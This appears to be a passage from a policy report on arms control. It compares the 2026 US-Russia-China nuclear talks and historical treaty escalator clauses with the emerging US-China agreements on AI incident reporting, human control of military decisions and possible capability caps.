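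NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before, said the outcome would be significant if the leaders committed themselves to talks and gave clear instructions to start them. They committed to talks but did not give clear instructions. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* makes the best case for the result by pointing out that in February the three governments had no joint channel at all. But it argues that the summit will matter only if the governments name negotiators at the G20 meeting in December and China also exports more refined fuel.

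At the summit, Xi called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons over time, as Chinese leaders usually do. But according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he did not repeat the traditional Chinese position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will take part in arms control.

He may well not have dropped the demand. As host, he had reason to avoid an old quarrel in front of his guests, and Li had repeated the demand at the UN a month earlier. Trump also seems to have heard it in private. Before the meeting, he told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me to do."

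If Trump's account is accurate, the demand has become much milder since Fu Cong's reply in 2020, because 2,000 fewer warheads would still leave the United States with several times as many as China. But Trump may have been paraphrasing an argument that nobody intended as an offer. He told Reuters afterwards that Xi agreed with him on limits in principle but that a deal would be hard to reach. Trump thought the difficulty was partly psychological, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*.

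Russia was the quickest to lower expectations. On 20 November its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with the United States and China together, although he allowed that the leaders' meeting might bring detailed discussion closer. He also thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, the newspaper Kommersant reported. About a week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said nobody had yet planned separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks and left the next steps to the foreign ministries, the Russian news agency Bashinform reported.

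The United States let New START lapse partly to bring China into negotiations, and nine months later China agreed to talk. This is weak evidence that the pressure worked, because China had not ruled out talks on nuclear risks even before the treaty ended, and it still has not agreed to discuss limits on its own weapons.

### What equal limits would do to unequal arsenals

The sizes of their arsenals help to explain why the three countries disagree so widely about nuclear limits. The table gives SIPRI's figures, rounded to 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and 600 for China.

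| Outcome | United States | Russia | China | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenals in January 2026 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 8.3 |
| All three cut by 20 per cent | 4,000 | 4,000 | 480 | 8.3 |
| The United States cuts 2,000 and China stops building | 3,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 5 |
| No agreement, and China reaches 1,000 in 2030 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| The United States and Russia come down to China's level | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1 |

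Cutting every arsenal by the same percentage does not change the ratio between them. Under a 20 per cent cut, China would have to scrap 120 warheads, about a year's production, and remain proportionally as far behind, so it has no reason to agree.

The cut of 2,000 that Trump mentioned would bring the ratio down to 5 to 1. The Pentagon forecasts that China will reach the same ratio in about 2030 just by continuing to build. The offer might still have value for Beijing, because a country that fears a first strike cares more about how many American weapons could reach it than about the ratio. A cut of 2,000 might remove many of those weapons, whereas 400 more Chinese warheads would remove none.

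The effect of a cut also depends on which warheads the United States gives up. Trump put the American arsenal at about 4,000. If that figure leaves out retired warheads, about 1,000 of SIPRI's 5,042 are already waiting for dismantlement, and Washington could count them towards the cut without weakening its forces. China would presumably object. Russia is a harder problem, because it would have 5,000 warheads to America's 3,000 unless it cut too. Washington could hardly accept that after complaining about Russia's lead in tactical weapons.

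The other obvious formula is a single ceiling for all three countries, such as New START's 1,550 deployed warheads. This would not stop the Chinese build-up that Washington complains about. Even if China deployed every warhead it has, it could add 950 more, which would take nine or ten years at its recent pace. Once all three countries reached the ceiling, the United States would have 1,550 deployed warheads against a combined 3,100 for two rivals that might act together. China would have to declare its forces and probably admit inspectors, while the thousands of warheads that the United States and Russia keep in storage would stay outside the limit.

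The day after the summit, Trump said that China would "catch us within 10 years". At 100 new warheads a year, China would have about 1,600 by 2036, roughly the number the United States could deploy under New START but less than half of Trump's figure for the American total. To reach 4,000 in ten years, China would have to build about 340 a year.

### Whether China would fit under 700

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar whom ECFR cites, counts missiles and bombers instead of warheads. By that measure, he notes, China would probably stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. ECFR suggests that all three countries could voluntarily promise to respect that limit, because it would require little change from China.

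The launcher counts support his argument. China has about 550 long-range launchers, which leaves it room for about 150 more. Kimball puts the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 each, so the American advantage over China is less than 1.5 to 1 in launchers, compared with more than 8 to 1 in warheads. Beijing probably prefers to talk about warheads because the larger gap better supports its refusal of three-way limits.

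Under a limit on launchers, China would not have to reveal how many warheads it owns. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, although missile-carrying trucks are harder to find. China would also have the same limit as the two larger powers, instead of agreeing to be permanently inferior. Kimball proposes freezing launchers at present numbers, which would be harder for Beijing to accept because it would have to stop at about 550 while the others kept nearly 800.

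But a cap of 700 vehicles does not limit warheads, because some missiles carry several. If each of China's 550 launchers held a missile with three warheads, they would carry 1,650 in total, more than New START allowed. The cap would also leave out missiles with ranges below 5,500 km. China has many of these, and some carry nuclear warheads. ECFR itself warns that an agreement without a formal verification system could become unstable.

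The promise would be worth little at first. China would give up only the option of going beyond 700 launchers, and the United States and Russia would give up nothing that New START had not already ruled out. But this is a good time to secure the promise as insurance. China may agree to a limit well above its current force because the limit would not yet constrain it, and it will become less willing as it approaches 700. If the United States waits until China has 690 launchers, Beijing will see the same limit as a demand to stop building.

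### Who should be at the table

In 2020, and again in Geneva in February 2026, Russia said that if talks include China, they should include Britain and France too. The Soviet Union also wanted to count British and French weapons in Cold War talks. The demand has some logic because both countries are American allies whose weapons could hit Russia, but it is also a convenient way for Russia to prevent three-way talks without refusing them.

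Britain's ambassador, David Riley, answered that his country keeps only a minimum deterrent and that talks should focus on the largest arsenals, naming China, Russia and the United States. China makes the same argument but does not count itself among the largest arsenals. His French colleague, Anne Lazar-Sury, said only that all nuclear-armed states should aim for credible measures to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Britain and France together have about 100 launchers, by Kimball's count, so a limit of 700 would not restrict them. ECFR thinks that joining small measures would require little of them and might help persuade China, but it does not expect them to like the idea.

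One possible venue is the P5 process, in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT meet from time to time. Experts from the group met in Cairo in December 2025 under British chairmanship, and China has taken part in its discussions of nuclear risk. Five countries will find it harder to agree than three, however, because each additional country has its own rivals to consider. Yeaw wanted a multilateral approach to address nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT as well, which would bring in more rivalries.

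Kimball prefers separate talks. The United States and Russia would keep mutual restraints and negotiate further cuts, while Washington proposed regular two-way talks to Beijing. China has not ruled out two-way talks, which would spare it the question of parity with Russia. But a new American–Russian limit would again leave China free to build up its arsenal, so that limit would last only if the talks with Beijing eventually produced one too. Beijing has also shown that it will suspend such talks over disputes about Taiwan.

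ECFR's most practical suggestion, which requires no agreement on numbers, is for the United States, Russia and China to notify each other before launching certain missiles and space rockets, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China do not. China has rejected calls for a new agreement, though it voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

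ECFR also suggests that China set up a counterpart to the 24-hour communication centres that the United States and Russia run to reduce nuclear risks. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called at Shenzhen for open channels and mechanisms to manage crises, but the joint statement does not establish any. Washington could propose such a centre to Beijing without waiting for Moscow, London or Paris.

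## Earlier treaties and the clauses they used against outsiders' growth

Washington let New START expire in 2026 partly because China was building up its nuclear arsenal outside the treaty. Naval negotiators in London in 1930 tried to solve the same problem with an escalator clause, which let the parties exceed their limits if a non-party built warships beyond a stated point. Later negotiators tried other approaches, including a fixed ratio and a quota that counted the other side's allies.

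### The London Naval Treaty of 1930

Five naval powers signed the 1930 treaty, but France and Italy could not settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean and stayed out of Part III, which capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 24 confines Part III to the United States, Britain and Japan (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). According to the New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three added Article 21 as an afterthought because France and Italy had stayed out.

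Article 21 applied if a party believed that new warships built by a state outside Part III "materially affected" its national security. That party had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why. It could then go ahead without proving its case or waiting, and the others had no veto, but they could make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship. The Washington Treaty of 1922 (reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand) had a similar clause about changed circumstances, but it led only to a conference.

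American officials disagreed from the start about what a proportionate increase meant. The navy secretary, Charles Adams, thought the United States could respond to another party's extra light cruisers with heavy ones, but Admiral William Pratt and Senator David Reed thought it could not.

Britain was the first to use the clause. In February, Davis (1936) reported in an American diplomatic telegram, *500.A15A5/646*, that the British meant to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that they would otherwise have to scrap by the end of the year. This would put them about 27 per cent above their limit of 150,000 tons. The New Zealand Herald gave two causes. The first was that states outside Part III had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. The second was that most of Britain's destroyers dated from 1917 to 1919 and were reaching the end of their permitted lives together. Between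 1933 and 1935, 117 of them came due for replacement, but only 27 new ones were built. The clause covered the whole shortfall, although the second cause had nothing to do with outsiders.

Britain first hoped to settle the matter by friendly negotiation, but Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, preferred that it formally invoke Article 21. In *500.A15A3/1777*, Hull reserved the right to keep a proportionate amount of extra destroyers if it did. Britain gave notice in July 1936, and the United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" do the same. Japan then decided to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines, although Article 21 seemed to let it respond only in the category Britain had named. In *500.A15A3/1817*, Bingham reported from London that the British did not understand how Japan had reached its figures but were not very alarmed by the submarines.

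So submarines in Europe led to bigger fleets in the Pacific, where neither the United States nor Japan had much to fear from France or Italy. The New Zealand Herald suspected that the real reason was antagonism between the United States and Japan. This was only a guess, but it fits the way one party's response to an outsider can alarm the other party.

Britain used the clause again in December 1936 to keep five old cruisers that it was due to scrap. Sir Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, told the Commons that the reason was "the deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4*, 1936). Article 21 applied only when a country outside the treaty built new ships, and Hoare cited no such construction. The United States did not object. Japan responded by keeping one small cruiser, the Tsushima, as Saito informed Washington in *500.A15A3/1864*.

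While the treaty was in force, no country left Part III because of French or Italian building. Britain used the escalator clause only to keep old ships, so its use did not start a building race. But the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, and Japan, one of the three powers bound by Part III, refused to join its replacement. The clause could not address Japan's refusal, because it was designed for states that had never accepted the limits.

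### The 1936 treaty and the Japanese battleships

The United States, Britain and France signed the replacement in March 1936. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of each type of ship, with a limit of 35,000 tons for battleships. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and give details of a ship at least four months before starting it. Article 2 barred the parties' shipyards from building oversized ships for any customer, including countries outside the treaty.

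The treaty had several escalator clauses. The table compares the two that mattered most with Article 21 of the earlier treaty.

| Clause | Trigger | What the parties may do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | A party believes that an outsider's new ships materially affect its security | Exceed their tonnage limits | None |
| 1936, Article 4 | A party to the 1922 treaty has not accepted a 14-inch limit on battleship guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Mount 16-inch guns | None |
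| 1936, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Depart from the limits as far as each thinks necessary | Three months, for consultation |

Article 4 in effect gave Japan a veto over the 14-inch limit. By January 1937, according to the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*, Britain was ready to tell Tokyo that every other major naval power had agreed to the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan would have to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan did not accept, and its refusal raised the limit to 16 inches for everyone, even though it had shown no one a ship. Later that year, in the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/883a*, the Americans again asked the other naval powers whether they would keep to 14 inches, but the limit stayed at 16.

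Article 25 was harder to use because invoking it depended on facts about an outsider's ships. In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", according to NavWeaps. On 5 February Britain asked Japan for information and assurances. Britain warned that, without a satisfactory answer by 20 February, it would assume Japan was building above the limits, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive.

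Japan had signed nothing that obliged it to answer, and it refused on 12 February, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515* (1938). In its reply, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, Japan argued that exchanging information would not bring fair disarmament while no treaty limited the total size of navies.

The Americans wanted to invoke Article 25 anyway. On 8 March, Hull (1938, *500.A15A5 Construction/127*) admitted that this was "open to serious objection", because there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He relied on Japan's refusal to give information, which he said definitely affected American security. His argument came closer to meeting the test in the 1930 treaty than the one in Article 25.

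At a meeting in London, France's representative said his government could not confirm that Japan was building larger battleships. He warned that the first departure from the treaty would affect the navies still observing it, since France would have to build larger battleships too. Johnson records the statement in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, along with a last approach from Japan, whose ambassador had asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had built nothing beyond the limits and did not intend to, to give figures for tonnage and guns, and to warn of any change. The British were not hopeful, and suggested starting the escalation at once and using the three-month wait for talks.

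The parties then had to agree on a new limit. Hull at first wanted none. The U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/154* records that the British strongly opposed this because they feared that other European navies would build larger ships and that the competition would spread to smaller types of ship. In May the Americans agreed to a ceiling, but according to the department's *500.A15A5 Construction/167* they would accept nothing below 45,000 tons.

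On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, by then the navy minister, told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower figure, would stay at 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*). Germany, which had a separate treaty with Britain, signed a similar protocol that day. UK Parliament records show that Italy joined the 1936 treaty in December 1938.

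The suspicion was right. Japan was building the Yamato class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, which were far above even the new ceiling. The 1938 escalation worked better among the parties, because it gave them a common ceiling when they would probably otherwise have had none. Britain chose to stay below it, which suggests that the parties were not all racing to reach it. The arrangement had lasted little more than a year when war began in September 1939, and the treaty allowed parties at war to suspend its limits.

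### A fixed ratio between Britain and Germany

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 instead limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. In the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), the ratio applies "in all circumstances", whatever other powers build. If "abnormal and exceptional" construction elsewhere violently upset the naval balance, Germany could invite Britain to examine the situation, but the ratio would change only if both agreed.

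The fixed ratio let Germany's permitted tonnage rise with Britain's. When Britain kept 40,000 more tons of destroyers in response to outsiders, the German quota could grow by 14,000 tons. An outsider's growth therefore raised Germany's limit whenever Britain reacted to it, and Germany did not have to invoke a clause. But Germany could not raise its limit itself if France or the Soviet Union built more ships, which was a demanding promise for a country with those neighbours.

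The agreement also had a looser rule for submarines. Germany could have up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. It could go up to 100 per cent if it judged this necessary, after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion", and Britain had no right to refuse.

Germany denounced the agreement on 27 April 1939. By then Britain had promised to defend several countries that Germany might attack, and the German Government (1939) called this a policy of encirclement that had destroyed the basis of the agreement. In its *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939), the British Government pointed out that exceptional building by other countries was the only general ground for changing the ratio, that Germany had not claimed it, and that neither side had a right to withdraw on its own. It also asked how Germany would ensure that any new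 agreement could end only with both sides' consent, but the two countries were at war ten weeks after the memorandum.

The parties never used the clause about outsiders, so the case provides little evidence about whether consultation works. The agreement failed because one party was preparing for a war in which the other might fight. The case shows that a government set on leaving can do so even when the treaty allows withdrawal only on narrow grounds.

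### Soviet attempts to count British and French weapons

An outsider may also be an ally of one of the parties. The Soviet Union complained throughout the Cold War talks that British and French missiles did not count towards American limits.

The first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed in 1972, froze both sides' long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44. Before signing, the Soviet delegation unilaterally stated that it would accept up to 50 such submarines, carrying 800 missiles, for the United States and its NATO allies together. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 missiles. The delegation said the Soviet Union would claim a corresponding increase if the allies exceeded their share.

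That left nine submarines and 144 missiles for the allies, which matches Britain's four submarines and the five that France had built or planned, each with 16 missiles. The statement was in effect a unilateral escalator clause, but the United States formally rejected it, so it created no right under the agreement. It was also never tested, since France's sixth missile submarine did not enter service until 1985, eight years after the five-year freeze was due to end.

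In the INF talks, the Soviet Union tried to tie its own limit to the number of missiles outsiders held. In December 1982 its leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in the European part of the country to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if the United States stationed none of its new missiles in Europe. The United States refused to negotiate over other governments' forces. Such a quota would also have let the Soviet Union match any growth in the British and French forces while the United States stayed at zero.

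Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. He could do so because the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach both countries. Keeping those warheads under a two-party deal therefore did more to remove the obstacle than any formula for counting outsiders' forces. Russia still wants Britain and France in any talks that include China, however.

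### The ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The formal notice did not accuse Russia of anything. It said that "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It called these the extraordinary events that jeopardised America's supreme interests. This is the clearest official case of erosion, because no other major arms treaty has ended with a party officially blaming only outsiders.

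The threat had changed because more countries outside the treaty might soon have missiles, but those countries were not building the missile defences that the treaty restricted. A naval-style escalator clause, which would have let the parties exceed their limits if an outsider built missile defences, would therefore never have applied. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a small national defence, but Russia refused because it feared that a small system could grow.

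Under the inequality set out earlier in this report, North Korea's missiles gave the United States a real reason to want the banned weapon. A few interceptors might stop a few missiles but could do little against Russia's thousands of warheads. The non-state groups in the notice gave it almost no reason, because they had no long-range missiles, and the attacks of 11 September, three months before, had used airliners.

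The threat from North Korea was also largely a forecast. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998 but did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. The administration had wanted missile defences before it took office and could easily have found the forecast persuasive for that reason, so the notice gives the official reason but may not give the whole motive.

Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement on deeper cuts that had never taken effect. But the two countries had already agreed in May 2002 to a new limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each. The growth of states outside the ABM Treaty ended its limit on defences, but Russia and the United States still limited the weapons they aimed at each other.

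### A test ban that lasted and a chip arrangement that helped outsiders

China and France never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and both carried out nuclear tests that it banned. China conducted more than 20 in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, and France conducted more than 40 in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union still kept to the treaty.

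The United States conducted more than 600 underground tests after 1963, so it would have gained little by leaving the treaty. Testing above ground again would not have made the Chinese or French weapons less dangerous. In the inequality, *v* was small and *s* was high. Fallout from the outsiders' tests reduced the benefit of clean air, but the parties still had much less fallout than if they had all kept testing above ground.

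France and China eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China announced in 1986 that it would not test in the atmosphere again. France and China could give up atmospheric tests only because they, too, had learned to test underground.

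The 1986 semiconductor arrangement between the United States and Japan instead helped outsiders grow. American companies complained that Japanese rivals were selling chips below cost. Japan agreed to monitor its companies' prices, including those on exports to other countries, and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. The Japanese government also pressed its companies to cut production. Memory chip prices then rose steeply, especially in 1988, and South Korean companies, which the arrangement did not bind, could sell at those prices. Samsung, the largest of them, became the world's leading maker of memory chips in the early 1990s.

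The dates only partly support the usual economic criticism that two governments raised prices and a third country collected the profits. Samsung had decided to make memory chips in 1983, three years before the arrangement, and it kept investing through heavy losses with cheap loans and money from its other businesses. Demand for computers also pushed up chip prices in 1988, and Japanese companies invested less after their country's financial bubble burst in the early 1990s. The arrangement probably gave Korean companies money and time at a useful moment, but it is hard to believe they would have failed without it.

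The two cases differ mainly in whether the parties' restraint benefited outsiders. French and Chinese tests did not become easier or more rewarding when the other nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere. But Samsung earned more on every chip when Japanese companies sold fewer chips at higher prices, just as American shale producers earned more per barrel when OPEC held back output.

### What an escalator clause can save

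Of these devices, good substitutes did the most to keep limits in force, and they needed no clause about outsiders. Among the clauses, only the naval escalators clearly worked as intended. They let Britain respond to French and Italian naval building without leaving the 1930 treaty, and in 1938 they let the remaining parties replace one ceiling with another instead of abandoning limits.

An escalator clause does not always keep a party in a treaty, however. In an earlier example, party A gained 100 from the other party's restraint and lost 120 to an outsider, so it wanted to leave. Suppose an escalator clause lets both parties build half of what they would build without a treaty. If this halves A's gain to 50 and its loss to 60, A still wants to leave. The clause keeps A in the treaty only if the first weapons A builds remove most of its loss to the outsider. If half the weapons remove four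 fifths of the loss, A has a gain of 50 and a loss of 24, so it stays.

Britain's old destroyers were a case of this kind, because they were useful against submarines and did not alarm the United States. The battleships of 1938 were different, because a battleship built to fight Japan was just as useful against any other navy. Even those of 45,000 tons would have been outgunned by the Yamato.

The choice of trigger also involves a trade-off between ease of use and resistance to abuse. Article 21 depended on a party's own opinion, so it was easy to use and easy to stretch, as Hoare did for his five cruisers. Article 25 required an actual ship, which should have made it harder to abuse, but Japan could hide the evidence and the Americans went ahead without it. Parties using a trigger based on facts need a way to see what the outsider is building, and the 1936 treaty gave them plenty of information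 about one another but none about Japan.

The naval clauses mostly made the loosening of the limits more orderly. This had some value, since three months of consultation gave France time to object and Britain time to argue for a ceiling. But the limits only rose, and neither treaty had a clause to lower them again if the outsider stopped building. The 1936 treaty promised only talks about a possible conference in 1941 on smaller ships.

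## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and which agreements outsiders could undermine

By December 2026, the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI, promised each other a channel for reporting incidents and reached a spoken understanding about military decisions. They had no limits on AI like the 1930s limits on naval tonnage and guns, which the naval powers could loosen when an outsider built more. An outsider's growth would do little harm to agreements like the ones they have, but it could do much more to a limit on how powerful AI systems may become.

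### What a cap would limit

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. The frontier moves, so a company that takes two years to match today's best model will have a powerful system but probably not a frontier model.

Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. An inspector can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

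A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on the compute used to train it. A limit on capability directly addresses what governments worry about, but developers can measure most of a model's abilities only after training it. Governments can check compute in advance, but a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, after three years the limit allows models that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start.

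### The dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding

American and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The next day the White House announced a regular "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says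 dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the White House published no definition.

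Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their own models. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

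Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before the three-way meeting that produced the declaration on nuclear war. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

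No official text settles the difference between the two versions. VOA reports that the governments left the understanding out of every written statement they released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring "that AI remains under human control". By contrast, both governments published Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained which operations count as major under the new understanding or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

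Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

### What the two governments say about slowing down

No agreement restricts what American or Chinese companies may train. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's November speech contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September he had said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

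Trump's position is less settled. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports that he told CBS he did not oppose guardrails but did not want them to put the United States behind China. After Shenzhen, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Bessent partly blamed a fall in the stock market on Democrats' wish to slow the construction of AI infrastructure.

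Chinese officials talk about safety and governance, but their statements on the dialogue do not propose slowing down either. Guo called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing the technology. Washington rejects that role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". So the two governments disagree about whether outsiders should help write the rules.

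The United States restricts China's access to compute by refusing to license sales to China of chips more advanced than Nvidia's H200. On 16 November it also tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting such chips in other countries' data centres. China never agreed to these limits, and they do not restrict American companies' training.

### Exchanging information and warnings

An agreement to share warnings does not require either state to give up a weapon or a product, so the two lose nothing by continuing to share them if a third country's AI improves. The American–Russian agreement on notice of missile launches dates from 1988 and is still in force, although China's missile force has grown many times over.

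An outsider's growth would still reduce the share of incidents the channel covers, because each government promised to report only incidents involving its own models. If American and Chinese developers ran 90 per cent of the systems that could cause a serious incident, and all the systems were equally likely to cause one, the channel could cover 90 per cent of such incidents. If outsiders came to run half the systems, it could cover only 50 per cent.

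The channel could also become more useful as outsiders grow stronger, because an attack by an unknown AI system would make each government suspect the other. Bessent already attributes any AI-based attack to Chinese models. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, so people outside China can run some of these models. A Chinese model used in an attack therefore does not prove that China was behind it. Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility, though Washington might not believe it.

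Exchanging test methods is risky, but the risk has little to do with outsiders. A good test of whether a model can help design a weapon also reveals what useful help looks like, which each side may not want to show the other. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control. Outsiders who copied the less sensitive tests without joining would help the parties, because the outsiders' models would probably be safer. OPEC's competitors, by contrast, gained at its expense when it limited production. Bessent seems to want outsiders to copy. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he talks about adopting American best practices and then rolling them out "to the world".

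He added that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. If he is right, they depend more on the American lead over China than on anything a third country does.

### Rules on how to use AI

A government that promises to keep humans in its military decisions gives up some speed. The pressure to break that promise comes first from the other party to the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

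A third country whose forces attacked at machine speed would add to this pressure, but how much depends on which of Bessent's two versions applies. A government can usually wait for a human to approve the start of a major operation, but not always when missiles or a swarm of drones are seconds away. Navies already have ship defences that can fire automatically. A rule covering "any military decisions" would be hard to keep against a faster outsider, much harder than one covering only the launch of major operations.

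The narrow rule also leaves the parties good substitutes for what it prohibits. They can automate surveillance, planning, targeting and defence as long as a person approves the operation. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The rule would allow this expansion. Political leaders also have reasons of their own to keep control of their armies, so they would probably follow most of the rule without an agreement. It is therefore unlikely to erode quickly, but it changes little.

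The agreement might weaken because violations are hard to see. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still "involved", and from outside, an operation that a person ordered can look the same as one that a machine started.

### A cap meant to limit rivalry

The two governments might adopt a capability cap because each fears what the other could do with a stronger system. As under the INF Treaty, each would gain from the other's restraint but lose more from its own as an outsider grew stronger. Every Chinese missile added to the American disadvantage, however, whereas an outsider whose models are below the cap would only reduce the parties' lead. Once the outsider passed the cap, the parties' losses might rise suddenly, because it could run as many copies of its model as its hardware allowed.

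How much of this a party will tolerate depends on what it thinks is at stake. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". If he is right, the United States has strong reasons both to hold China back with a cap and to fear an outsider that the cap does not bind.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these reasons compare. Let *V* be what the United States gains if it wins the race and *L* what it loses if anyone else wins. Suppose that without a cap, the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning, China 35 per cent and an outsider 5 per cent. The United States can then expect 0.6*V* − 0.4*L*. Suppose that if both countries keep to a cap, neither wins, but an outsider has a 10 per cent chance. The United States can then expect −0.1*L*, so the cap is better for it if *L* is more than twice *V*. If outsiders grow stronger and their chance under the cap rises to 30 per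 cent, while the odds without a cap stay the same, *L* must be more than six times *V* for the cap to be better, and at 40 per cent the cap is never better.

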